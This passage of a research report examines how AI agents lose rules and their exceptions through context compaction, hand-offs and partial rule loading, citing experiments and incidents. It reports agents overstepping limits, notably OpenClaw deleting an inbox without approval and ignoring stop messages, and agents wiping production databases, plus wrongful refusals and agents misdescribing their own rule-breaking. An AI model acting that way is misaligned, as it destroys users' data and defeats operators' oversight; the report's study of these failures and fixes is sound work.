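| Full history with the instruction | 65.1% |
| Summary with the instruction added at the end | 98.4% |

By the effective-retention formula given earlier, the instruction kept 28% of its effect after compaction, the highest score for any open model in the study. But the same formula gives only 36% for the full history. The instruction had already lost most of its effect before any compaction because it was about 100,000 tokens back.

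A second test by Wang and colleagues points to the opposite conclusion. The model could write freely and call tools instead of choosing between two answers, which is closer to an agent's real work, and the test used six instructions whose violation was easy to detect. Compaction by gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt removed nearly all of the instructions' effect. Compliance was 73% with the full history and 32% after compaction, close to the 28% measured when no instruction was given. It was almost 100% when the instruction came after the summary.

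Wang and colleagues also collected 126 instructions that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the sessions in which coding agents worked on those issues. No compaction method retained more than 28.6% of the instructions, but the model still chose the compliant response 80% to 86% of the time after compaction. The rate was 80.2% for a method that retained under 1% of the instructions. Many of the instructions apparently describe what a model would do anyway, so losing them reduces compliance less than one would expect from the retention rate.

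### Local rules are the ones at risk

Chen's main experiment tested both rules that models would follow unprompted and rules that they wouldn't. Each of its 1,323 episodes put an agent in one of nine situations. In most conditions, the session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did unrelated work before receiving a request that it couldn't fulfil without breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the result didn't depend on a model's judgement.

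None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in the full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When the models were never given the rule, the pooled rate was 47%.

The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where a language model judged that the summary had kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where it judged that the summary had not. Those counts include sessions that Chen had tampered with, but three other judges rechecked 81 compaction episodes and found similar rates, 0% and 40%. As with the clearance goods in the invented shop, the agent often did what the rule required even when the summary had dropped it.

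Five of the nine rules were local ones that only an employer could have set, and the other four were general safety norms. The table shows how much violations increased after compaction for some rules of each kind.

| Rule | Kind | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Local | 67 points |
| Send no email outside the company | Local | 62 points |
| Buy nothing over $100 | Local | 43 points |
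| Don't delete production data | General | 14 points |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | General | 0 points |

The average increase was 50 points for local rules and 6 for general norms. Models learn in training to refuse many dangerous requests, so they keep refusing when the written rule is gone, but they can't have learned one company's spending limit that way. A safety test that includes only obviously harmful requests would miss most of the effect. A shop's returns policy is almost entirely local, and an agent can't infer from general norms that members have a year to return items.

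Chen then had three models write summaries for one another to find out whether the writer or the reader of the summary was responsible. The table shows how often the agent broke one of the five local rules, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

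Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser is well supported, since GLM looked safe with its own summaries but broke the rules in about half of the episodes with other models' summaries. The agent also matters, contrary to what Chen concludes, since DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude when both used DeepSeek's summaries. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should therefore test it together with the agent.

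The effect of compaction also depended on how the rule reached the agent. In a test with three models, violations did not rise after compaction when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software did not compact. They rose by 50 points when the rule came in a user's message, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Policy text that an agent finds by searching arrives as a tool result, so compaction can remove it.

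Chen set tight limits on summary length, so the 30% figure applies to harsh compaction. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The problem also occurred outside Chen's own software. With the summariser from LangMem, a widely available memory toolkit, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

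### Why a good task score can hide the loss

Coding benchmarks show little sign of this problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three long benchmarks and started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The summaries still lost rules. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summaries lacked 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

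Part of that rise probably comes from which models reached so many compactions, because the GPT models compacted more often and lost more rules each time. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenCode's prompt had instructed all of these models to keep constraints.

The scores stay high partly because the goal is fixed and the agent's progress is in files, so it can recover most of what it needs by reading its own work. They also stay high because the tests check whether the finished program behaves correctly, and a program that the agent built from downloaded source code would pass as easily as an original one.

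Salle and colleagues adjusted the scores on two of the benchmarks by giving every run that broke a rule a zero. Ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agent had compacted, but adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule, so this doesn't show that compaction caused the violations.

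Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction happened, and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall, or 24.5% according to a second judge. They lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of those that limited what the agent could change. This last group is the closest in the data to scope conditions.

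The 81% survival rate is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%, partly because over a third of the 269 instructions said what to build, which Wang and colleagues would have treated as the task itself. Without those, survival was still about 74%. The remaining difference probably comes from better summarisers and from instructions that were more relevant to the work than metric units are to a research task.

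Salle and colleagues also measured how often agents broke the rules that their summaries had lost. On ProgramBench, agents broke a lost rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a surviving rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 surviving ones that did (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction.

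These rates are far below Chen's, mainly because Chen always followed the compaction with a request that the rule forbade. In ordinary work, such a request may never come. Half of the lost instructions in the real sessions never became relevant again. Chen's 30% is therefore the risk when a request goes against a lost rule, and the rate over all sessions is probably much lower.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

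If summaries lose rules, the software can store the rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the software attached to the end of each summary. Retention rose to 90–95% in the three kinds of conversation, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

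Chen re-inserted the exact words of the rule after every compaction, a method called pinning. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and pinning used about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents too cautious. In 84 runs on requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, agents completed 99% of the requests with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the full history.

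The two methods have different weaknesses when a policy has exceptions. The small model rewrites each instruction as a single sentence, which could drop a condition. It also reads only what the user wrote, so a returns policy that the agent opened from a file would never reach the list. As described, the procedure only adds instructions, so if the user later says "go ahead and delete them", the old instruction to wait would still be on the list, and the agent might wrongly refuse. Pinning keeps the original wording, but someone has to identify the right passage, including any exception on another page. If an operator pinned only the shop's 30-day sentence, the agent would wrongly refuse members more consistently.

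When a policy is long, the pinned text may not fit. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) simulated 48 cases in which rules competed for limited space. In 25 of them, software that pinned as much as it could went ahead with some rules missing. When the software first checked that every applicable rule would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. Pinning without this check can therefore produce a partial view of the policy. The simulation tested the software that assembles the context, and no model acted on the result.

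Santos-Grueiro also replayed real agent histories with less context space. Rules in a protected part of the context always survived. The same rules placed in the ordinary conversation disappeared or lost their force once the space was small enough, except where the software ignored the limit. However, none of the original histories had used more than about 11% of its available space.

In a separate test of 90 runs with five models, no agent proposed a forbidden action. This seems to conflict with Chen's results, but the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the runs, and the tool descriptions hinted at what was forbidden. Zero violations in 20 runs is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 14%.

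### When the rule survives without its qualifier

Santos-Grueiro gives an example closer to a lost exception. An agent may delete release files only if a verification step succeeds, but a summary drops this precondition and leaves an instruction to clean up the files "when appropriate". A summary could also err in the other direction and keep only a ban on deletion.

| What the context contains | Verification succeeded | Verification failed |
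|---|---|---|
| Delete only if verification succeeds | Delete | Keep |
| Delete | Delete (right) | Delete (wrongful permission) |
| Do not delete | Keep (wrongful refusal) | Keep (right by luck) |

The measures in the main compaction studies would not reliably catch these errors. Wang and colleagues told their judge to count an instruction as retained "even if paraphrased or shortened", unless it was too weak to recover. Under that test, a judge could well accept "do not delete" without its condition. Chen's rules are mostly plain prohibitions, with few conditions for a summary to drop. Salle and colleagues split compound instructions into single ones before checking them, so a rule and its exception could count as two items. Their results don't show how often one survived without the other.

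Santos-Grueiro defines two measures that would separate the errors. A shortened rule is sound if it permits nothing that the original forbids, and complete if it adds no restriction that the original lacks. "Delete" is unsound and "do not delete" is incomplete. None of these studies reports how often real summaries of rules with exceptions fail each test. The closest measurement is MemFail, described earlier, which checks whether memory systems keep the condition on a stored fact about a person. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists what other recent work on compaction has tracked: instructions, working state, commitments and facts.

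*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented insurance application that loses qualifiers as it passes through several agents, before a human underwriter decides on it. The file records a large earlier loss of $180,000 that is still under investigation. One agent condenses the file into a risk profile that keeps the amount but omits the words "under investigation", a gap in earlier cover and some pending litigation. Each summary is accurate, and a checker that compared it with the previous one would pass it. The underwriter approves the application, which would have gone to further review based on the original file.

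Kurady and colleagues support the example with a figure from a study they cite as Lee et al., a different work from the Unfinished-Bench paper. As they report it, facts that tell the reader how to interpret other facts made up 25% of the source material and 9% of the text after one round of compression. Those are shares of each text, not survival rates, but they allow a comparison:

$$\frac{\text{survival rate of context-setting facts}}{\text{survival rate of other facts}} = \frac{0.09/0.25}{0.91/0.75} \approx 0.30$$

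A context-setting fact was thus about 30% as likely as any other fact to appear in the summary, whatever the summary's length. Kurady and colleagues also report that longer summaries in the same study hardly reduced the number of changed decisions. The 30% figure is second-hand, and it concerns facts about a case rather than clauses of a policy. If exceptions behave like other context-setting text, though, a summary would drop them far more often than the rules they qualify.

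The wording of a hand-off can weaken a rule without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) starts with a fixed reason to stop, such as a missing approval, and rewrites the message that passes it to the next agent. One version puts a deadline before the reason to stop, and another turns a named person's duty into an optional check. For each of these versions, a model audited 120 hand-offs and found lost information in 28.3% of them, compared with none when the next agent received the original state. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) sets up a related test, in which a hand-off may pass on sensitive facts without the rules for using them.

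In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the loss happened during ordinary delegation. A coordinating agent had to build software by instructing a coding agent, and it failed to pass on needed context in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). Most of these were compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored an average of 0.18 and the others 0.44. Weaker coordinators lost more context and may also have built worse software for other reasons, so the lost context may not explain the whole difference. The study tracked one required detail that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each failed to pass on in 4 of 18 builds, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 always passed it on.

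Kurady and colleagues propose keeping the original submission and working out the decision again from it before acting, though they admit this can take nearly as much work as doing the whole job without automation. A written policy is easier to handle because the document usually still exists. If a summary or hand-off names the document and section behind each rule, the next agent can find the full text, but the software has to require the agent to open it before acting.

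## Incidents and records from deployed systems

Reports of real incidents rarely include the text the model had when it acted, so it is often unclear whether a condition was missing from that text. In the compaction experiments, by contrast, researchers knew which instruction was missing from each summary.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used the AI agent OpenClaw to sort email. It had worked well on a small "toy" inbox for weeks. In February 2026, Yue asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This meant the agent needed her approval before deleting anything. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reprinted her posts about what happened next.

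The agent deleted emails without approval. In the screenshot that Willison describes, it ran a series of email commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for trashing everything from before February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she shut down its processes there by hand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports the loss of the whole inbox.

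The screenshots show the commands and the ignored messages, but the explanation is Yue's own. She wrote that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible because a toy inbox may never fill the context window, which would explain why the agent behaved well for weeks. In the simulated inbox that Wang and colleagues built, the agent deleted nothing until after compaction. But confirming that the instruction was gone would require the summary that replaced the conversation, which neither the screenshots nor the press accounts include.

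One of the agent's later messages seems to contradict the diagnosis. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged remembering the order to wait and said it had "violated" it. Taken literally, this would mean the instruction was in its context all along. However, Yue had by then asked it to explain itself, and her question may have repeated the instruction. Agents' accounts of their own conduct are also poor evidence. In the HANDBOOK.md runs, for example, agents cited sections they had broken.

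When asked whether other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed one. A leftover instruction would presumably have applied to the toy inbox too, so it probably isn't the whole explanation, but it could have made things worse once the instruction to wait was gone.

The lost instruction also does not explain why the agent did not stop after Yue sent three messages telling it to, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may have held the messages back until the current commands finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". All of her messages contained other words, so OpenClaw may have treated them as ordinary text for the model.

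Yue had given the instruction only in the chat. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software rebuilds the system prompt on each run from a fixed set of files, including AGENTS.md. An approval rule in one of those files would have been in the context again after compaction. The agent later saved such a rule to a memory file and called it a hard rule, but it still works only if a model reads and follows it.

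### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A dispute over an airline refund has a fuller record because a tribunal set out the evidence. The facts here come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. In a reply that Moffatt saved as a screenshot, the chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page about the policy, under which the airline did not accept requests after travel was complete.

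Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned the time limit either. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, the day before the flight home, so travel was arguably not yet complete, but the decision doesn't address this. Air Canada refused, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

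Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers said the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

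The airline's last argument relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets. Rivers rejected the argument because the airline hadn't given the tribunal a copy of those terms. Like an agent that sees only part of a policy, he had been told about a clause he couldn't read, and he put the burden of producing it on the party relying on it.

Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, most of the $880 Moffatt had claimed, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

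The decision doesn't show what text the chatbot had. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have given prewritten answers instead of using an LLM. In that case, an employee may have written the sentence incorrectly or left it in place after the policy changed. The link in the reply shows only that a person or a program had connected the phrase to the right page.

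The reply expressly invited claims from people who had already travelled, so it contradicted the condition instead of just leaving it out. If a search had missed the restriction, the reply might have mentioned the 90 days without saying when the customer had to apply. This is weak evidence, but an outdated or badly written source seems at least as likely as a failed search. The case shows that a customer lost money because an answer lacked a condition, but it can't be counted as an example of retrieval failure.

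Rivers didn't need to know the cause to assign liability. His reasoning would presumably also apply if a search had missed the page, so an operator who links every answer to the full policy may still have to pay when an answer is wrong.

### Safety rules that a shell command bypassed

Programmers often publish logs and settings with their complaints, which makes causes easier to trace. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one well-supported episode, an agent acted without rules that applied to its work.

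A Claude Code user kept safety rules in subfolders of a project and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. The software loaded them only when the agent opened a file with a dedicated reading tool. But in automatic mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands. It edited files that way, so the rules never entered its context. One command wrote an invisible character into a document and corrupted it. The user noticed days later, when Git began treating the document as binary data, and by then the backups also contained the corrupted version.

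A controlled demonstration in a related report supports the user's account of the cause, confirming that the rules loaded only through the reading tool. The agent therefore had permission to edit the project but lacked the conditions that applied in those folders. It is less certain that having the rules in its context would have prevented the corruption, because agents also break rules they have read.

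Yan also describes the opposite error. A Codex user had explicitly agreed to a delegated review, but the software rejected the review because the agreement arrived in another task's output and not directly from the user. The refusal seemed wrong to the user, who couldn't see the restriction on where consent could come from. Because that restriction caused the refusal, it isn't clear that a missing passage in the model's context played any part.

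### What coding agents load today

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code loads a folder's rules when the agent reads, writes or edits a file there with the built-in tools, or views one with a simple shell command such as "cat". That is more ways to load the rules than the user in that episode had. The documentation doesn't list editing a file by shell command. If the folder's rules are in a file named AGENTS.md, only the reading tool loads them.

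By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it. A programmer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes therefore stops the agent from reading the team's rules in AGENTS.md, unless they also change a setting.

A rule can load without the condition that limits its scope. A team can limit a rule to certain files by listing them in a header. Claude Code removes this header before it puts the rule in the context, so the model may receive a rule such as "never change these values" without being told which files it covers. If the header contains a formatting error, Claude Code ignores it and applies the rule to every file. An invalid file pattern matches nothing, so a rule that depends on it never loads. Writing the scope into the rule's text would at least give the model the condition whenever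 the rule loads.

Systems differ widely in their size limits and in which parts of an oversized text the agent still receives. The table gives figures from Anthropic, OpenClaw and Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, which covers a tool for building agents.

| Text | Limit | What the agent gets if the text is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, instruction file loaded at the start | 4 MiB | Nothing |
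| Claude Code, rules loaded on demand | 40,000 to 200,000 characters, depending on the model and context window | The start, with a note to read the rest |
| Claude Code, index of the agent's own notes | 200 lines or 25 KB | The start |
| OpenClaw, each instruction file | 12,000 characters by default | A shortened file |
| Docker Agent, each tool result | Optional, set by the operator | The start and end, with a marker for the missing middle |

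OpenClaw limits each file to about 2,000 words and all files together to 60,000 characters. The longest handbook in the HANDBOOK.md benchmark, at roughly 300,000 characters, would exceed every fixed limit in the table except the first. In Docker's case, if the agent opened a policy as a tool result, it would see the opening rules and the last section but not an exception halfway through.

Almost any written policy would fit within the 4 MiB limit on Claude Code's main instruction file. Anthropic nevertheless recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably, and suggests moving rules that concern only part of a project into files that load on demand. Moving rules this way reduces the risk that the model overlooks a clause but increases the risk that the clause never loads. The safest rules to move are probably those that matter only when the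 agent is working on the files that trigger loading. A limit on deleting data is riskier to move, because it may apply to a command that never opens any of those files.

According to Anthropic, rules for particular folders or files reload after compaction only when the agent next works with a matching file, so the agent may act without them until then. Packaged skills also reload, but if together they exceed a limit, the software drops the oldest ones. Users can run compaction themselves and say what the summary should focus on, but they must know in advance which instruction will matter.

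### Better-known deletions

Several widely reported deletions probably had causes other than missing conditions, although they look like cases of it. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The operator had therefore supplied both the prohibition and its exception, and the most likely explanation is that the agent didn't follow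 the instructions. Evidence that compaction had removed the prohibition before the deletion would make that explanation less likely.

About a month earlier, Claude Code had deleted 2.5 years of data from the course website DataTalks.Club while moving it to another server. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss to overreliance on the agent and weak safeguards, and doesn't mention a missing rule. In another case, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. This would be an example of an agent seeing only part of a policy only if a log showed that the agent no longer had the freeze instruction when it acted.

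Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that employees said the agent had an operator's permissions and the engineers hadn't obtained the usual second approval. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. Both accounts concern who could authorise the change, and neither involves a missing passage of policy.

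A closer example is a 2026 outage on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon states that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon's statement doesn't specify what the wiki page lacked. The tool saw only part of the policy if a newer page had the right condition and the tool didn't retrieve it, but not if nobody had written the new condition down. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance, which would fit either explanation.

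### Why these reports can't give a rate

A single reliable report is enough to show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes what harm it caused. Estimating how often it happens requires the number of sessions in which it could have happened, which collections of incident reports don't include. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) filtered 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of them of high or critical severity. Constraint violations were among the most common types. The 547 failures are a share of complaints, and that share would fall if users filed more complaints about installation problems.

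People are also more likely to report dramatic errors. If agents wrongly deleted something 1,000 times and wrongly refused something 1,000 times, and users reported 10% of the deletions and 1% of the refusals, the public record would contain 100 deletions and 10 refusals. The inbox deletion probably got so much attention because Yue's job is to make AI follow instructions.

Researchers narrow the sample again when they select cases for their detail. Yan looked for episodes with real consequences and a clear account of what the user expected. None of the 30 reports describes a user noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after damage had occurred. The selection partly explains this pattern, because a user who catches an agent in time has much less to report. The last batch of reports Yan read also contained five new kinds of technical fault, so there are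 probably others that the 30 episodes don't include.

A workshop on AI agents for a community of curators is a rare case where the number of sessions is known. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) examined the logs of 37 active participants who used Claude Code for about four hours. The software compacted the context 71 times, affecting 32 of the participants. An instruction file restricted the agent to the development server, and the agent complied in every session.

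That result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the conditions were favourable. If participants' sessions were independent, zero violations among the 32 who had a compaction would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% per participant. The rule was in a CLAUDE.md file, and if that was the project's main one, the software would have reloaded it after each compaction. An instruction typed into the chat would have been a harder test. The sessions may also have included few requests that gave the agent a reason to use another server.

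It is harder to determine why incidents happened than to count them because, as Al Hasan and Biswas note, public reports often omit the exact prompts. They describe a user who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any existing code, after which the agent changed a configuration file. The agent may have disregarded the instruction, or the instruction may have dropped out of its context before the change. Vendors can face the same uncertainty. When a Cursor user complained in the company forum thread *Auto mode doesn't pay attention to rules*, the reply listed two possible causes, one of which was that the rules had never loaded.

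An operator can prepare for such questions by recording what the agent had at each step. In Claude Code, a hook (a small program that runs at a set point) can log which instruction files load, when and why. That log would have shown the problem with the subfolder rules, but not the one Yue suspected, because her instruction was never in a file. For a case like hers, the operator also needs to save every compaction summary and any search results. With those records, an investigator could use the rerun test to check whether restoring the missing words changes what the agent does.

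## Whether models notice missing conditions and whether training helps

An investigator can learn from saved logs that a condition was missing, but only after the agent has acted. Ideally, the agent would notice that its excerpt might be incomplete and read further before acting. Models are fairly good at declining to answer a question when the text doesn't contain the answer, at least if the prompt tells them to. A missing exception is harder to notice because the text does contain an answer, but a wrong one.

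### Whether the text can settle the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell when search results lack the information a model needs. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

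This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can run it while an agent is working. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from standard datasets. The best models of 2024 did well when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining (declining to answer), though 35% to 62% of their responses were still correct. A model is much less likely to guess correctly when the answer depends on one shop's private terms.

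The test can fail to detect that an exception is missing. Suppose the invented shop's agent has only the 30-day sentence, and a member asks to return a kettle on day 60. "No, the limit is 30 days" is a plausible answer given that text, so the context would probably be rated sufficient. Joren and colleagues also describe sufficient context as containing all the information needed for a definitive answer. The excerpt fails that stricter standard, but a rater that has only the excerpt can't detect the failure, because the members' clause isn't in it.

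One of the tested raters splits a long context into 1,600-token pieces and judges the whole context sufficient if any piece is. This works for questions such as where someone was born, because further reading rarely changes a clear answer, but not for rules with exceptions, because one piece can look sufficient when the next may contain an exception that reverses the decision.

### Telling a model to stay within the text

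A simple instruction prevents most attempts by models to fill an obvious gap in their reference material. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models material that addressed only some parts of a three-part question. One user asked whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered. One version of the material addressed only the first and last parts, which made "free for all of you" an easy guess.

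With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then told them to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part, and the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material covered.

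The instruction didn't stop the models from dropping qualifiers. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the required score is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". An agent that drops a qualifier from a policy loses a limit on when the policy applies, even though that limit was in its context. It is unclear how often this happened. One grader model found added or strengthened claims in 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while a stronger grader found them in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's labels matched the stronger grader's on only 22 of 30 parts, and the study used 30 cases.

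These gaps were also easy to spot because the user had asked about each part by name. When a customer asks to return a kettle, the 30-day sentence answers their only question, so there is no obvious gap.

In a closer comparison, Setiawan (2026) tested the same questions with different sets of passages in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. The passages in one set were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer. In another set, Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

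Three small models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When a passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the name planted in the passage. Asking the models to reason first about whether the context was sufficient made little difference.

The 30-day sentence is true, unlike Setiawan's edited passages, but it could mislead a model in the same way because it is relevant, clearly worded, and supports a wrong decision, and nothing around it contradicts it. Larger models may be more careful. Setiawan also tried asking each model the question without any passages and abstaining if the answer conflicted with the one it gave with them. That cut the rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. It wouldn't help with a private policy, because the model has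 no memory of the policy to compare with the excerpt.

### Detecting text that is gone

Models have had trouble finding missing text even with the original beside it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100 on the F1 measure, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes. Models found inserted lines much more easily, and three scored about 99.5 when asked to find lines from Harry Potter added to a poem.

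Fu and colleagues suggest that this comes from attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. A removed line leaves no tokens to draw on. To test the idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had cut something.

| Model | Score without markers | Score with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
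| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because markers would make the task easier for any reader. They do suggest that marking cuts in a policy is worthwhile. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may have trouble noticing that a long policy lacks one exception.

The scores in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are a poor guide to current models, because 2025 models still top its leaderboard and models have improved greatly since. An agent that has both the full and shortened versions of a document can also run a program to compare them exactly, but an agent that sees only part of a policy can't do this because it has only the shortened version.

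*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes written by AI. When a panel rechecked suspected errors, it upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission leaves the checker nothing to quote. Markers can't help such a checker, according to the study, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the gap. An automated search for a better prompt instead produced one that has the checker look for each item on a list.

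An operator could apply both remedies to policies. The software that cuts a file or selects chunks has the original, so it can mark every gap. It can also give the agent a list of things that often change the outcome of a return, such as membership, product class and recalls. The agent would then check whether its excerpt covers each one. Like any list of exceptions, this one would include only what its writer thought of.

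### Cues that remain in an excerpt

Even without added markers, an excerpt often contains signs that it is incomplete.

| Cue | What may be missing | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Subject to section 9" or "except as stated below" | An exception in a known place | Open that section |
| Section 3 followed by section 5 | Everything in section 4 | Open section 4 |
| A term such as "Eligible Goods" with no definition | A scope condition | Find the definition |
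| A notice that the software shortened the file | Anything after the cut | Read the rest |
| A fact about the case that the rule doesn't use, such as Gold membership | A rule for such cases | Search for that fact |

The first cue is the most useful, because it shows that an exception exists and where to find it. Only the last cue doesn't depend on how someone wrote or cut the policy. In the washing-machine example, the customer's Gold membership was a reason to run a second search. But most facts about a customer have no effect on a return, so an agent that followed up every unused fact would search constantly.

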